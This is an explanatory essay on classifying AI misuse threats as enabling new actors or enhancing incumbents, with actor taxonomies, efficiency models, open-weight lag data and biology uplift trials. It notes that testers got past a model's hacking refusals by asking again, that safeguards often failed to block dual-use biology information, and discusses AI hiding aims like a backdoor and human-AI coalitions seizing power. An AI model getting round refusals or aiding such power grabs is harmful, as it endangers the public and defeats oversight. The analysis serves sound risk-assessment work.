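# Stronger incumbents or new actors: sorting AI threats by who gains capability

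## Two kinds of AI threat

People can use artificial intelligence (AI) to do harm on purpose. Researchers, AI companies and governments mostly call this danger "misuse". They try to reduce it by training AI systems to refuse dangerous requests and by limiting who may use the most capable systems. Whether these measures help depends a good deal on who the harmful user is and what that user could have done without AI.

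Two imaginary cases show the difference. In the first, a man with a grudge and no scientific training wants to make a biological weapon. He can find papers online, but he cannot tell which steps matter or why his attempts keep failing. Without help he would give up, but an AI system coaches him through the work. In the second, a head of government already has police, informers and a camera on every street, but far too few officers to look at the footage. An AI system reviews all of it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) points out that a face-recognition system, once developed, can cover many camera feeds for much less than human analysts would cost.

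The man with the grudge is a *newcomer*, an actor who could not carry out the harm without the AI system. AI gives him *enablement*, raising his capability to the level the harm requires. The head of government is an *incumbent*, an actor who could already carry out the harm, or already holds the power in question, without the AI system. AI gives her *enhancement*, making her action larger, faster, cheaper or harder to stop. Both labels depend on the harm as well as the actor, so a ransomware gang is an incumbent at extortion but a newcomer at germ warfare.

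*Uplift* is how much better a person or group performs a task with AI than without it. The *baseline* is what the actor could do without the AI system, using other available resources such as a search engine, a textbook or a hired chemist. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways civilization could fail, describes a user's effective capability as a function of the user's unaided capability, the AI's capability, and whatever outside access the two have between them. The formula contains no measured values, and it allows for assistance that does not help. The paper adds that showing AI amplified someone's capability requires a comparison with an explicit baseline.

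If *C* is what an actor can do at baseline, *C*′ is what the same actor can do with AI, and *T* is the level a given harm requires, then uplift is *C*′ − *C*. Enablement means that *C* < *T* ≤ *C*′. Enhancement means that *C* was already at or above *T*, and *C*′ is higher still. The size of the uplift doesn't by itself show whether AI has enabled an actor, because enablement also depends on how far the actor's baseline was from the threshold. If a weapon takes ten steps, someone who can complete three with a search engine and six with AI has doubled their performance but still can't build it. Someone who can complete nine steps unaided needs an uplift of only one step.

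### Two meanings of "misuse"

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that the word "misuse" covers two threat models that need separate analysis and different remedies. He made the argument in a comment on *Buck's Shortform*, his thread of brief posts on an AI safety forum. The comment dates from about November 2024, since a copy of the forum page from about the start of September 2025 marks it as ten months old. Stafforini's online bibliography dates it to 18 August 2019, the day Shlegeris opened the thread.

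He calls one threat model the "democratization of offense-dominant capabilities", in which weak actors gain something that greatly increases the harm they can do. An offense-dominant capability helps attackers more than defenders. The danger is much smaller if the same AI strengthens everyone's defenses. His standard example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a biological weapon beyond its present skill. His precedent is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that tried seriously to produce biological weapons and failed. It did make nerve gas, with which it killed people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. By the definitions above, the sect was already an incumbent in chemical attacks, and AI could have made it a newcomer in biological ones.

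The other threat model is "power concentration risk", in which AI gives people who are already powerful far more power over everyone else. In Shlegeris's examples, government leaders might use AI to stage a self-coup, seizing powers that the law denies them, and then install a permanent totalitarian regime. A regime might stay in power through a level of surveillance that is impossible today. The chief executive of an AI company could also use its systems to become dictator of the world. This last example fits the word "incumbent" less neatly, because the executive already controls the AI and a rich company but not a country. Like the head of government, though, he can use the AI without going through anyone else.

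The remedies differ for the same reason. A developer can guard against the terrorist by training its models to refuse even when a user tries to trick them, or by removing dangerous knowledge from the training data. The developer controls these measures, so on Shlegeris's account they do little if its own chief executive is the one with the plan, or if a government takes the system over for its own purposes. One reply in the thread disputes that refusals would be useless against a company's leaders. Shlegeris instead proposes transparency, so that a tiny conspiracy has less chance of grabbing power unnoticed, and points to TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) for examples. He also suggests computer security against theft of the models, and measures against insiders. He acknowledges that these are limited, adopting the words of a commenter called jbash,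 who wrote that the main worry is people who "will be fully authorized to misuse" the models, rather than thieves.

On this basis, Shlegeris argues that much discussion of misuse concentrates on measures that help only against weak actors, while its rhetoric suggests that they also deal with powerful ones. He compares this to a motte-and-bailey, a tactic in which a speaker defends a modest claim when challenged but otherwise benefits from a bolder one. Here the modest claim is that terrorists must not get AI for mass harm, and the bolder one is that work on misuse prevention will solve the major misuse risks, so that the people building AI are not creating huge risks by doing so. Shlegeris thinks the confusion draws money and effort towards the lesser danger, though he asserts without argument that power concentration is the greater one.

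Published definitions support the part of the accusation about where the work goes. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines misuse risks as harm that a user intentionally causes with an AI system "against the intent of the developer". A scheme by the developer's own leadership falls outside that definition, although the paper also mentions that AI may concentrate power in the individuals who control it. The US AI Safety Institute's 2024 draft guidance on misuse had a similar scope. It covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, deception and abusive sexual imagery, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), an advocacy group that commented on the draft. CDT found this too narrow, but on different grounds, since people can also deliberately misuse models to spread bias and convincing falsehoods.

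The part about rhetoric is harder to support. A document that openly defines misuse narrowly doesn't mislead readers about its scope, and Shlegeris quotes no one making the bolder claim in his comment. Some writers also keep misuse and concentration of power separate. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on ways AI could go badly wrong, lists catastrophic misuse and concentration of power as different families of outcome. It notes that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI consider misuse catastrophes, usually cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The gap Shlegeris describes is real, but it can arise without any intent to mislead, because a company writes its misuse policy with its customers in mind.

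The division of harms also doesn't quite match the division of actors. In his October 2024 talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said that misuse differs radically depending on who does it, and gave biological weapons as an example. Discussions of these weapons tend to feature terrorists with a freely available model, but the worst ones have probably come from militaries. A state weapons program that uses AI to work faster is a case of enhancement, and neither of Shlegeris's lists of examples includes it.

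### Cheap weapons and costly ones

The idea behind this distinction is much older than AI. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, an essay published in the weekly *Tribune* on 19 October 1945, Orwell complained that newspapers had said almost nothing about the most urgent question: "How difficult are these things to manufacture?" He recalled rumours from before the bomb fell that once physicists had split the atom, almost anybody could have the weapon, and some "lonely lunatic" in a laboratory might blow up civilization. President Truman's remarks suggested instead that the bomb was extremely expensive and that only three or four countries had the industry to make it.

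Orwell thought the difficulty of making an atomic bomb determined what kind of danger it posed. His general rule, to which he expected exceptions, was that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make tend towards despotism, while ages in which it is cheap and simple give common people a chance. He counted tanks, battleships and bombing planes among the first kind of weapon, and rifles, muskets and hand-grenades among the second. The musket was fairly effective and so simple that people could make it almost anywhere, which helped the American and French revolutions to succeed. He wrote that a simple weapon "gives claws to the weak", so long as there is no answer to it. He expected two or three super-states to agree tacitly not to use the atomic bomb on one another and to threaten only people who could not retaliate.

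The count was too low, since nine states now have nuclear weapons, but no private person or group has ever built one, and on that point he was right to ask about cost. He also saw neither outcome as simply good or bad. He thought a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have plunged the world back into barbarism, but might also have ended the centralised police state.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) builds a typology of vulnerabilities around a thought experiment about a cheap bomb. Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited means of preventing crimes before they happen, the world has limited means of governing itself, and people's motives vary widely. A *type-1* vulnerability, or "easy nukes",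 exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who would want to destroy everything are enough to make devastation extremely likely. The harder a weapon is to use, the more damage each use must do for the outcome to be as bad. The paper's abstract gives the example of do-it-yourself biology tools that let anybody with basic training kill millions.

*Type-2a*, or "safe first strike", concerns powerful actors who can devastate civilization and whose situation gives them a reason to do so, for instance an arms race in which whoever strikes first wins. Neither side has to be mad or even malicious, since each may strike because it expects the other to. Shlegeris worries about a different danger, lasting domination, which may involve no devastation at all. Orwell's super-states, at peace with each other and impossible to overthrow from below, are closer to that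 danger.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that the world is drifting towards easy nukes. People often say that small groups can do ever more damage with guns, germs or computers, he wrote, but he had not seen a data series showing such a trend. His doubt does not invalidate the typology, and Bostrom did not claim that the world is already vulnerable. But it does mean that anyone who says a particular technology creates new actors should be able to identify some of them.

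The answer to Orwell's question differs between building AI and using it. Building a leading system takes data centers that only a few companies and states can afford. Using one may cost no more than a subscription, or very little if the developer releases it as an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Brundage and colleagues accordingly predicted that, without adequate defenses, more actors would carry out attacks and existing attackers would attack more often.

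They derived the prediction from a few properties of the technology. They call a system "efficient" if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person could, and "scalable" if more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. Efficient systems that spread quickly let more people carry out an attack, and scalable ones let existing attackers strike far more often. As attacks become cheaper, targets that used to be too much trouble become worth attacking. Their main example is spear phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message tailored to one victim. A good message takes skilled labor, because the attacker has to choose a target, study that person's friends and colleagues, and write something plausible. If software does part of this work, people who don't speak the victim's language can carry out such attacks, and experienced attackers can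 send tailored messages in bulk.

Other effects in the same analysis fit the two categories less well. Attackers who can stay anonymous and never have to see their victims may become more willing to attack, which raises the danger without changing what they can do. Some attacks would be new to everyone, including great powers. For example, no team of humans could choose the flight path of every drone in a large swarm. New capabilities can also come from causes other than AI. Brundage and colleagues mention that the Islamic State became able to launch attacks from the air because hobby drones had become cheap, and an assessor who credited that change to AI would get the baseline wrong.

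### What depends on the distinction

To test whether AI gives new actors a dangerous capability, an assessor can give untrained people a task, let only some of them use the AI system, and compare how often each group succeeds. The assessor would learn almost nothing from this trial about the threat from a head of government, who can already have people watched and arrested. To assess that threat, the assessor needs to find out how many officers the system replaces, and whether those officers, or a court, could previously have refused to cooperate.

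The two kinds of threat largely call for different safeguards and institutions. A developer can guard against new actors by screening its customers, monitoring how they use its systems and closing their accounts. It is poorly placed to police itself, and even less able to police the state whose laws it obeys. Legislatures, courts, the press and the developer's own staff have to do that, and they need to know how company and government leaders are using the technology.

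The two aims can also conflict. Bostrom's remedy for a vulnerable world includes greatly expanded preventive policing, which would give a government the kind of surveillance that worries people who fear concentrated power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which separates "bottom-up" misuse by citizens from the "top-down" kind, concedes that keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few might reduce the risk of terrorism but could worsen inequality of power if governments or corporations misuse it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) finds the same conflict in an economic model of the decision to release an open-weight model. When privileged actors have substitutes for a withheld model and others have none, withholding it preserves the privileged actors' lead. Release can narrow that lead, but it also raises the capability that hostile users can deploy.

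## How to sort a threat

Withholding a model may protect people or entrench somebody, depending on who would have used it, so an assessor has to sort the threat before choosing a remedy. It's better to start from a particular harm than from the AI system, because the answer to what people could do with a system in the worst case is usually "almost anything". The sorting then takes five steps.

1. Name the harm and the capability it needs. "A cyberattack" is too loose. "Shutting down a regional hospital's computers for a week" is definite enough for someone to work out the skills, tools, money and people it takes. This is the required level, *T*.
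2. List the actors who might attempt it, in tiers by skill, money, numbers and intent.
3. Fix each tier's baseline, *C*. If the question is what a new AI model adds, the baseline includes the older models that anyone can already use.
4. Estimate what each tier could do with the new system, *C*′.
5. Check whether the tier crosses *T* (enablement) or was already at or above it (enhancement).

The third possible answer in the last step is that the tier falls short of *T* even with AI. The assessor should then record the size of the gap, because the next model may close it.

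### A list of actors

The second step is harder than it looks, because people who write about dangerous users often don't describe them. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) collected every description of an attacker from the safety policies of the twelve leading AI developers that had published one by April 2026. Magic, one of the smaller companies, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, had mostly published no such policy, though they can't withdraw a model once it is released.

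Zhang's remedy, from his master's project at Tsinghua University, is a matrix of six attributes that he drew from research on terrorism, weapons and hacking. An assessor picks a tier, or a range of tiers, for each attribute. Zhang wants developers to do this before they test a model, much as medical researchers register a trial before they run it.

| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
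|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (with AI) | Prompts a model through ordinary interfaces | Runs own copy of a model | Builds tools and workflows around models | Alters a model's weights | Goes beyond what the field thought possible |
| Prior domain knowledge | None that is relevant | Knows concepts, can follow protocols | Some specific expertise, can plan | Works and troubleshoots alone | Mastery, can innovate |
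| Organizational capacity | One person or a cluster of up to 4 | About 4–12 people, informal leader | 12–30, defined roles | 30–100, central command | 100 or more, institutional memory |
| Operational infrastructure | Public resources | Restricted or institutional access | Own purpose-built facilities | Large, sustained facilities | (no fifth tier) |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1 million | $1–10 million | Over $10 million |
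| Time horizon | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | 1–6 months | Over 6 months |

To set the money tiers, Zhang looked up what past attackers spent, in 2026 dollars. The stabbing of a British member of parliament in 2010 cost at most $75, the September 11 attacks about $900,000, and Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas program about $69 million. He also cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. If those plots are typical, a drop in a capability's price from $1 million to $50,000 lets far more plotters afford it than a drop from $100 million to $10 million.

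The time tiers have a weaker basis. Zhang used the length of planning in American terrorism cases for physical attacks, and the time intruders spend inside a network before anyone notices for hacking, which had a median of 14 days in 2025. He acknowledges that these are different phases of an operation.

An actor can rate high on one row and low on another. A small cell of homegrown extremists may have little money and no laboratory but plenty of knowledge and patience. Calling such a group "moderately capable" would hide what it lacks and whether AI can supply it, which is what an assessor most needs to know.

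Simpler lists serve narrower purposes. Zhang describes one from RAND, an American research institute, that ranks potential thieves of AI models in five levels, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The second level is a single competent professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, grades hacking tasks by the experience they require. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) uses four grades: technical non-expert (such as a data analyst), apprentice (one to three years in cybersecurity), practitioner (three to ten years) and expert (ten or more). For biological weapons, Zhang borrows three categories from the political scientist Sonia Ouagrham-Gormley. Novices have a general education, sub-experts have advanced theoretical training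 in a discipline but have never worked on a weapon, and experts have both theoretical knowledge and practical experience.

The matrix omits intent, and it gives the number of people in a group but not the number of such groups. An assessor has to add both, because a profile that fits a hundred thousand scientists with no wish to do harm is a different problem from one that fits a dozen who want to. The matrix also covers only hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it leaves out legal authority and control over the AI system itself.

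The tiers are also harder to apply than the table suggests. Zhang places a radicalized researcher in the second tier for AI skill, which means running one's own copy of a model, but describes the researcher as having little experience beyond consumer chatbots, which fits the first tier. He places a criminal group in the third tier for infrastructure, which means owning facilities, but says the group rents them. Since the matrix's inventor applies it inconsistently, two assessors will disagree, and they should record a reason for each tier they choose.

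### Five cases

Zhang's radicalized researcher is a *lone biological attacker*. He has graduate training in microbiology, access to a shared university laboratory, less than $1,000 and several months to work. He knows his field but has never made a weapon, so if the harm is an outbreak that kills thousands, an assessor would probably place him below *T* at baseline. He might need AI to help him plan a long project and work out why a step failed, but not to teach him microbiology. If planning and troubleshooting are all he lacks, the result is enablement. Zhang therefore suggests testing this case with people who have doctorates, using planning tasks rather than quizzes.

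A *ransomware gang* breaks into organizations, locks their files and demands payment. Zhang's example is a group of five with an informal leader. It has between $50,000 and $1 million, hacking tools it bought, and a time horizon of less than a week. If the harm is extorting money from small companies, the gang is already above *T*. AI can provide enhancement by giving the gang information about each target and helping with methods its members don't know, so that it hits more victims in the same week. The assessor then has to repeat the exercise for people who want to form such a gang but can't get the tools to work. For them, the same system may provide enablement for the same crime.

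A *state hacking unit* might carry out a long, secret intrusion into another government's networks. Such a unit can already do this, and would be at or near the top of every row in the matrix. AI changes how many operations the same staff can run. AISI built a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into fully, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. One long attempt by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85, whether or not it succeeded. Nobody was defending the network, so this figure is weak evidence of what it would cost to enter a real ministry. But the test does illustrate the right measures for an incumbent, which are cost and expert time per operation.

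*Mass surveillance by a government* can be an enhancement or an enablement, depending on how the harm is defined. In a hypothetical city, 100,000 cameras produce 2.4 million hours of footage a day. An officer who watches eight screens for eight hours covers 64 of those hours, so watching everything would take 37,500 officers on duty each day. The government has 3,000, enough to watch 8 percent of the footage. It could already follow known opponents, so AI is an enhancement if that is the harm. If the harm is watching everybody all the time, 3,000 officers couldn't do it, and an AI system that reviews all the footage is an enablement. The matrix can't separate these cases because it rates a government at the top for money, organization and time in both, and doesn't include the missing resource, which is people willing to do the watching.

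The remaining case is *a coup by a company's leaders*. In the baseline, the chief executive has no AI system but keeps his fortune, staff and connections. He is below *T* because he would still need soldiers, police and officials to obey him to seize a country, and they have no reason to. If AI systems could replace enough of those people, he would cross *T*, which makes him a newcomer to this harm even though he is one of the most powerful people in his industry. This verdict follows from the definitions, but it would be a misleading guide to a remedy, since screening customers does nothing to stop the developer's own chief executive. The assessor should therefore record who controls the AI system next to the verdict. A president planning a self-coup starts from a higher baseline, since some soldiers and officials already take orders from the office.

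### Why one advance usually does both

In the ransomware case, one system enhanced the gang and enabled its imitators. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) worked out a general reason for this, using training data, in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*. They let *f*(*d*) be the performance of an AI system trained on an amount of data *d*, and assumed that more data always helps, with diminishing returns after some point. A more efficient method works as if everybody had more data, so performance becomes *f*(*g*(*d*)), where *g*(*d*) is greater than *d*.

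Because *f* always rises, *f*(*g*(*d*)) is greater than *f*(*d*), so everyone does better with the data they have. Tucker and colleagues call this the *performance effect*. If *g* has no jumps, some smaller amount of data now gives the performance that used to take *d*. This is the *access effect*, and it lets in people who had too little data before.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, made the same argument about money. A developer invests *i* dollars in computing, the price of chips determines how many operations that buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines how much performance the operations yield. Performance is therefore a function of investment, *p* = *f*(*i*), provided there is enough data. As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, the whole curve moves up. This one shift both raises the performance a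 given investment buys (the performance effect) and lowers the investment a given performance requires (the access effect). Pilz and colleagues report that training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

In a purely illustrative example, let performance be the base-10 logarithm of "effective dollars", meaning dollars multiplied by an efficiency factor that starts at 1. A $100 million model then has performance 8, and a $1 billion model has performance 9. Suppose some harm requires a model with performance 8, and the actors have everything else they need. If efficiency improves tenfold, that model costs only $10 million, and the developer with $1 billion moves from 9 to 10.

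| Budget | Before | After | Result for this harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 7 | 8 | Enablement |
| $100 million | 8 | 9 | Enhancement |
| $1 billion | 9 | 10 | Enhancement |

Whoever publishes the improvement gives the extra point to all three rows and can't limit it to the first. So it makes little sense to ask whether an advance in AI is enablement or enhancement without naming an actor.

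The rows stay one point apart because a logarithm turns multiplication into addition. This depends on the simple formula, and real curves may behave differently.

If performance were proportional to effective dollars, the same improvement would widen every gap tenfold. Pilz and colleagues present their own curves as conceptual and make no claim about the slopes.

The same performance gain can also be worth much more to one actor than to another. Tucker and colleagues point out that the value of an AI capability depends on its complements, the other resources an actor can use with it. If better software makes users spend 5 percent more time on a service, a company with a billion users gains far more than one with a thousand. Similarly, a government that already has cameras and police gains more from an improvement in AI than one without them. They also note that better methods extract more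 from data an organization already holds, so surveillance can become more intrusive without new cameras.

Over time, the two effects lead actors to gain the same capability one after another, starting with the best funded. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget, and a "Capability X" that appears at a certain level of performance. The large investor gets X first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor is well past X and may have found another capability. If X is dangerous, the delay before less well-funded actors get it gives others time to prepare.

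### Ceilings, prizes and released weights

Actors with less money can catch up if performance has a ceiling. Suppose that nothing in the illustrative example can score above 9. The $1 billion developer then gains nothing from the first tenfold improvement, and the $10 million actor catches up after the second. The access effect continues after the performance effect has stopped. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s and had little left to gain. Near a ceiling, defenders can no longer count on having the better model, although a rich defender can still run more copies.

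Some capabilities that seem close to their ceiling can still improve enough to help an incumbent that works on a large scale, even if a small user would notice no difference. Tucker and colleagues calculate that a system that is right 99 percent of the time completes 99 tasks, on average, before its first error, while one that is right 99.9 percent of the time completes 999. For a police force that checks a million faces a day, that improvement cuts the number of daily mistakes from 10,000 to 1,000.

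An actor's rank can also matter more than its absolute capability. An efficiency gain that reaches everyone leaves the ranking unchanged, so Tucker and colleagues expect it to change nothing in a market where the leader takes everything. Pilz and colleagues add that a leader may keep its position even after losing its technical advantage, because customers find it troublesome to switch. In a direct contest, such as a lawsuit or a race between stock traders, a small edge may win the whole prize. A struggle for control of a state could work the same way, which is a reason not to be reassured by a narrow gap in performance.

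Leading developers also increase their spending. Pilz and colleagues put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-3 at about $4.6 million in 2020 and cite reports of up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. If the $1 billion developer in the example raises its budget to $10 billion while efficiency improves tenfold, it reaches 11 points instead of 10, and its lead over the $10 million actor grows from two points to three. Developers also keep some of their best methods secret, so those methods move the curve up only for them.

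The analysis so far assumes that people can use only the models they train, but in practice most people use someone else's. A company that sells access over the internet can monitor its customers and cut them off. If it releases the weights or someone steals them, it loses that control, and the price of a level-8 model drops from the cost of training it to the cost of running it. The access effect, which might otherwise have taken years, then happens within hours.

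How soon this happens depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score on a general index that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, because the lag grows by a day every day until the next release. Epoch AI, a research organization with its own index, estimated in May that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026.

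The lag is longer in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, bases its estimate on a comparison of GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, with earlier closed models. In July, AISI had measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other fields from this, so the figure shouldn't be applied to biology. The estimate also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. All these estimates measure the lag from closed models that outsiders could test, so the companies' unreleased models may be further ahead.

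If developers keep releasing weights at the present rate, a newcomer who needs an unguarded model has to wait roughly three months for new general abilities and half a year for new hacking abilities. The guards that remain on released models are weak. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. A long attempt cost an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the same kind of attempt with Claude Opus. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, as of August 2025, models that fit on a home computer's graphics card matched the best performance from a year or less earlier.

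An incumbent with its own models hardly needs anyone else to release one. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo argues that states that build biological weapons will have AI whether or not anyone releases it, while open models might help everyone else with defense. Because open models give capability to actors who lack their own, someone worried about states could want more openness, while someone worried about terrorists wants less. Any rule on releasing weights has to weigh both concerns.

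### Where the sorting goes wrong

The verdict depends on where the assessor puts *T*. If the harm in the illustrative table needed a level-7 model instead of a level-8 one, the actor with $10 million would have been above *T* from the start, and "enablement" in the first row would become "enhancement", even though the actor and the technology were the same. The surveillance case depended on the same choice, whether to define the harm as watching some people or watching everyone. Often no fact settles which description of the harm is right, so the assessor should try a few and report whether the verdict changes. If it does, a policy based on the verdict depends on how the harm was described.

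Mid-skilled actors are harder to sort because the definitions treat *T* as a line that an actor is either above or below, while attempts at a difficult crime succeed only some of the time. A sub-expert might succeed in one attempt out of ten alone and in four out of ten with AI. In a sense this person could already carry out the harm, which makes AI an enhancement. But someone who expects to fail nine times in ten may well never start, and for that person AI looks like enablement. It is more accurate to report the two probabilities than to choose a label. Such cases are not rare, since the record of AI-assisted cyberattacks suggests that attackers of middling skill gain the most.

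Assessors also tend to apply one label to an actor across all harms, although each label holds for only one. An assessor who has classed an extortion gang as an incumbent could overlook that AI might teach it to damage a power station. Assessors can avoid this mistake by starting again from the first step for each harm.

### Coalitions of people and AI systems

All five steps assume a human actor who uses an AI system as a tool. Ngo disputes that assumption. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, he challenged the usual division between misuse and *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues harmful aims of its own. He argued that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mean telling it to do something by itself, and that what follows will look much the same as if the AI had started it.

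He supported this with parallels in technical work. Largely the same equipment can monitor what users ask and what models do. An AI that hides its aims until the right moment resembles one with a *backdoor*, a secret trigger that somebody has planted, because certain inputs suddenly change the behavior of both. He proposed that people think instead about a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately. He said it usually isn't necessary to know which members are in charge.

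Grace (2020) had already questioned the division on related grounds in *Misalignment and misuse*. She described a businessman, Bob, whose AI offers him a bargain in which he gets a great business and the AI gets the future, at the expense of the rest of the world. She argued that this outcome needs both a misuser and a misaligned AI, so it makes little sense to blame the values of only one of them.

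Replacing the list of actors with Ngo's unit, the coalition, would lose too much, because the coalition fits only some of the five cases well. It fits the company coup very well, because AI systems would be doing the work of soldiers and officials, and it might be hard to tell whether the executive or the systems were making the decisions. It doesn't fit the lone biological attacker, who may want to kill people without wanting power over anyone, or the ransomware gang, which wants money. A state hacking unit or a government that watches its citizens may be acting entirely within its own country's laws, so whether the coalition fits them depends on what "illegitimate" means.

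But it exposes a weakness in the third step. The assessor finds the baseline by asking what the people involved could do without the AI system. If the AI supplied the plan as well as the labor, those people might never have tried on their own. Their baseline still shows how much the AI adds to their power, but not how likely the attempt was. If an AI system acts with no human partner, there is no human uplift to measure, so the assessor should test what the system can do alone and what it tends to do.

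The distinction between newcomers and incumbents still holds, because Ngo relies on it too. He ranks coalitions from small to large, and says that people who fear the small ones worry about AI spreading too widely, while people who fear the large ones worry about control of AI being too concentrated. A terrorist cell with an AI member still has to reach a level of capability it couldn't reach before, while an army with an AI member was already at that level.

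## How to test whom AI helps: trials with novices and experts in biology

For most harms, an assessor can only guess what an actor can do without AI (*C*) and with it (*C*′). In biology, researchers have tried to measure both, in trials that give AI to only some of the participants. These trials used to be small and rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and found that only Anthropic had reported one, with groups of eight to ten people. Larger trials have appeared since. Depending on which one they read, someone might conclude that AI makes novices four times as good at biology or that it makes no difference.

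### How an uplift trial works

Researchers first decide whom to recruit, because a trial measures help only for people like those who take part. Even "novice" covers a wide range. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) accepted adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) wanted people with a little training. For the biological part, they required one college course in the subject and excluded anyone who had finished a degree in it. Neither trial provides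 much evidence about how AI would help a radicalized microbiologist with access to a university laboratory.

The *control group* gets the same task and resources as the group with AI, except for the AI. In Hong and colleagues' trial, its members could search the web, watch videos and read discussion forums, but they couldn't post questions or send email. This restriction makes the comparison cleaner but probably sets the baseline too low, since a real attacker could write to a scientist with a plausible cover story. A trial could instead let both groups use every realistic source of help, and AI would still be the only difference between them. Because control groups usually have no AI, measuring what a new model adds to older ones would require a third group that uses an older model.

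Researchers assign people to groups at random, so that the groups differ only by chance in talent, patience and experience. Graders could still favor one group, so they shouldn't know who had AI. Hong and colleagues had two couriers collect the samples and shuffle them before anyone assessed them. Participants always know whether they have AI, because there is no placebo for a chatbot, and those without it may try less hard.

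A trial can turn the models' safeguards off to help a company decide whether it needs them, or leave them on to test whether they work. Hong and colleagues used models without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges, to find out what the models could do. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) left safeguards on while testing people on computer-based problems, and 89.6 percent of participants still reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harmful as well as useful purposes.

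A trial's outcome measure might be a finished task, a test score, the time taken, or an expert's rating of a written plan. Researchers should choose it in advance, or they may be tempted to report whichever measure came out best. The measured effect of AI can also be negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

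A trial also has to be large enough. Its *statistical power* is the chance that it will detect a real effect of a given size. Suppose a job has three parts, a novice has a 40 percent chance of completing each, and success at one doesn't affect the others. Then 6.4 percent of novices will finish all three. If AI raises each chance to 50 percent, 12.5 percent will finish, nearly twice as many. But with 76 people in each group, that is about five finishers against nine or ten, and chance often produces a gap of that size.

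### Novices in the laboratory

Two small pilots showed how hard it is to pick a task. In 2024 Anthropic gave eight people some basic laboratory work. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no evidence of uplift, but all the participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. If nearly everyone succeeds without AI, a trial can't show whether AI would have helped.

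Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory and asked them to carry out a common three-day procedure with bacteria. Five people had OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet, and three of them finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without AI. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favor would still occur by chance about one time in four. After a second attempt, four of the five with AI had finished. The paper describes one more success in the group without AI, which would make two, but gives that group's total as three.

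Experts at Los Alamos also helped participants who got stuck, which may have hidden failures that AI would have prevented. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that trials of this kind should aim to describe where and how AI helps instead of seeking statistical significance, because people vary too much. That is sensible for a trial of ten people, but a description of how people used AI can't by itself establish that they would have failed without it.

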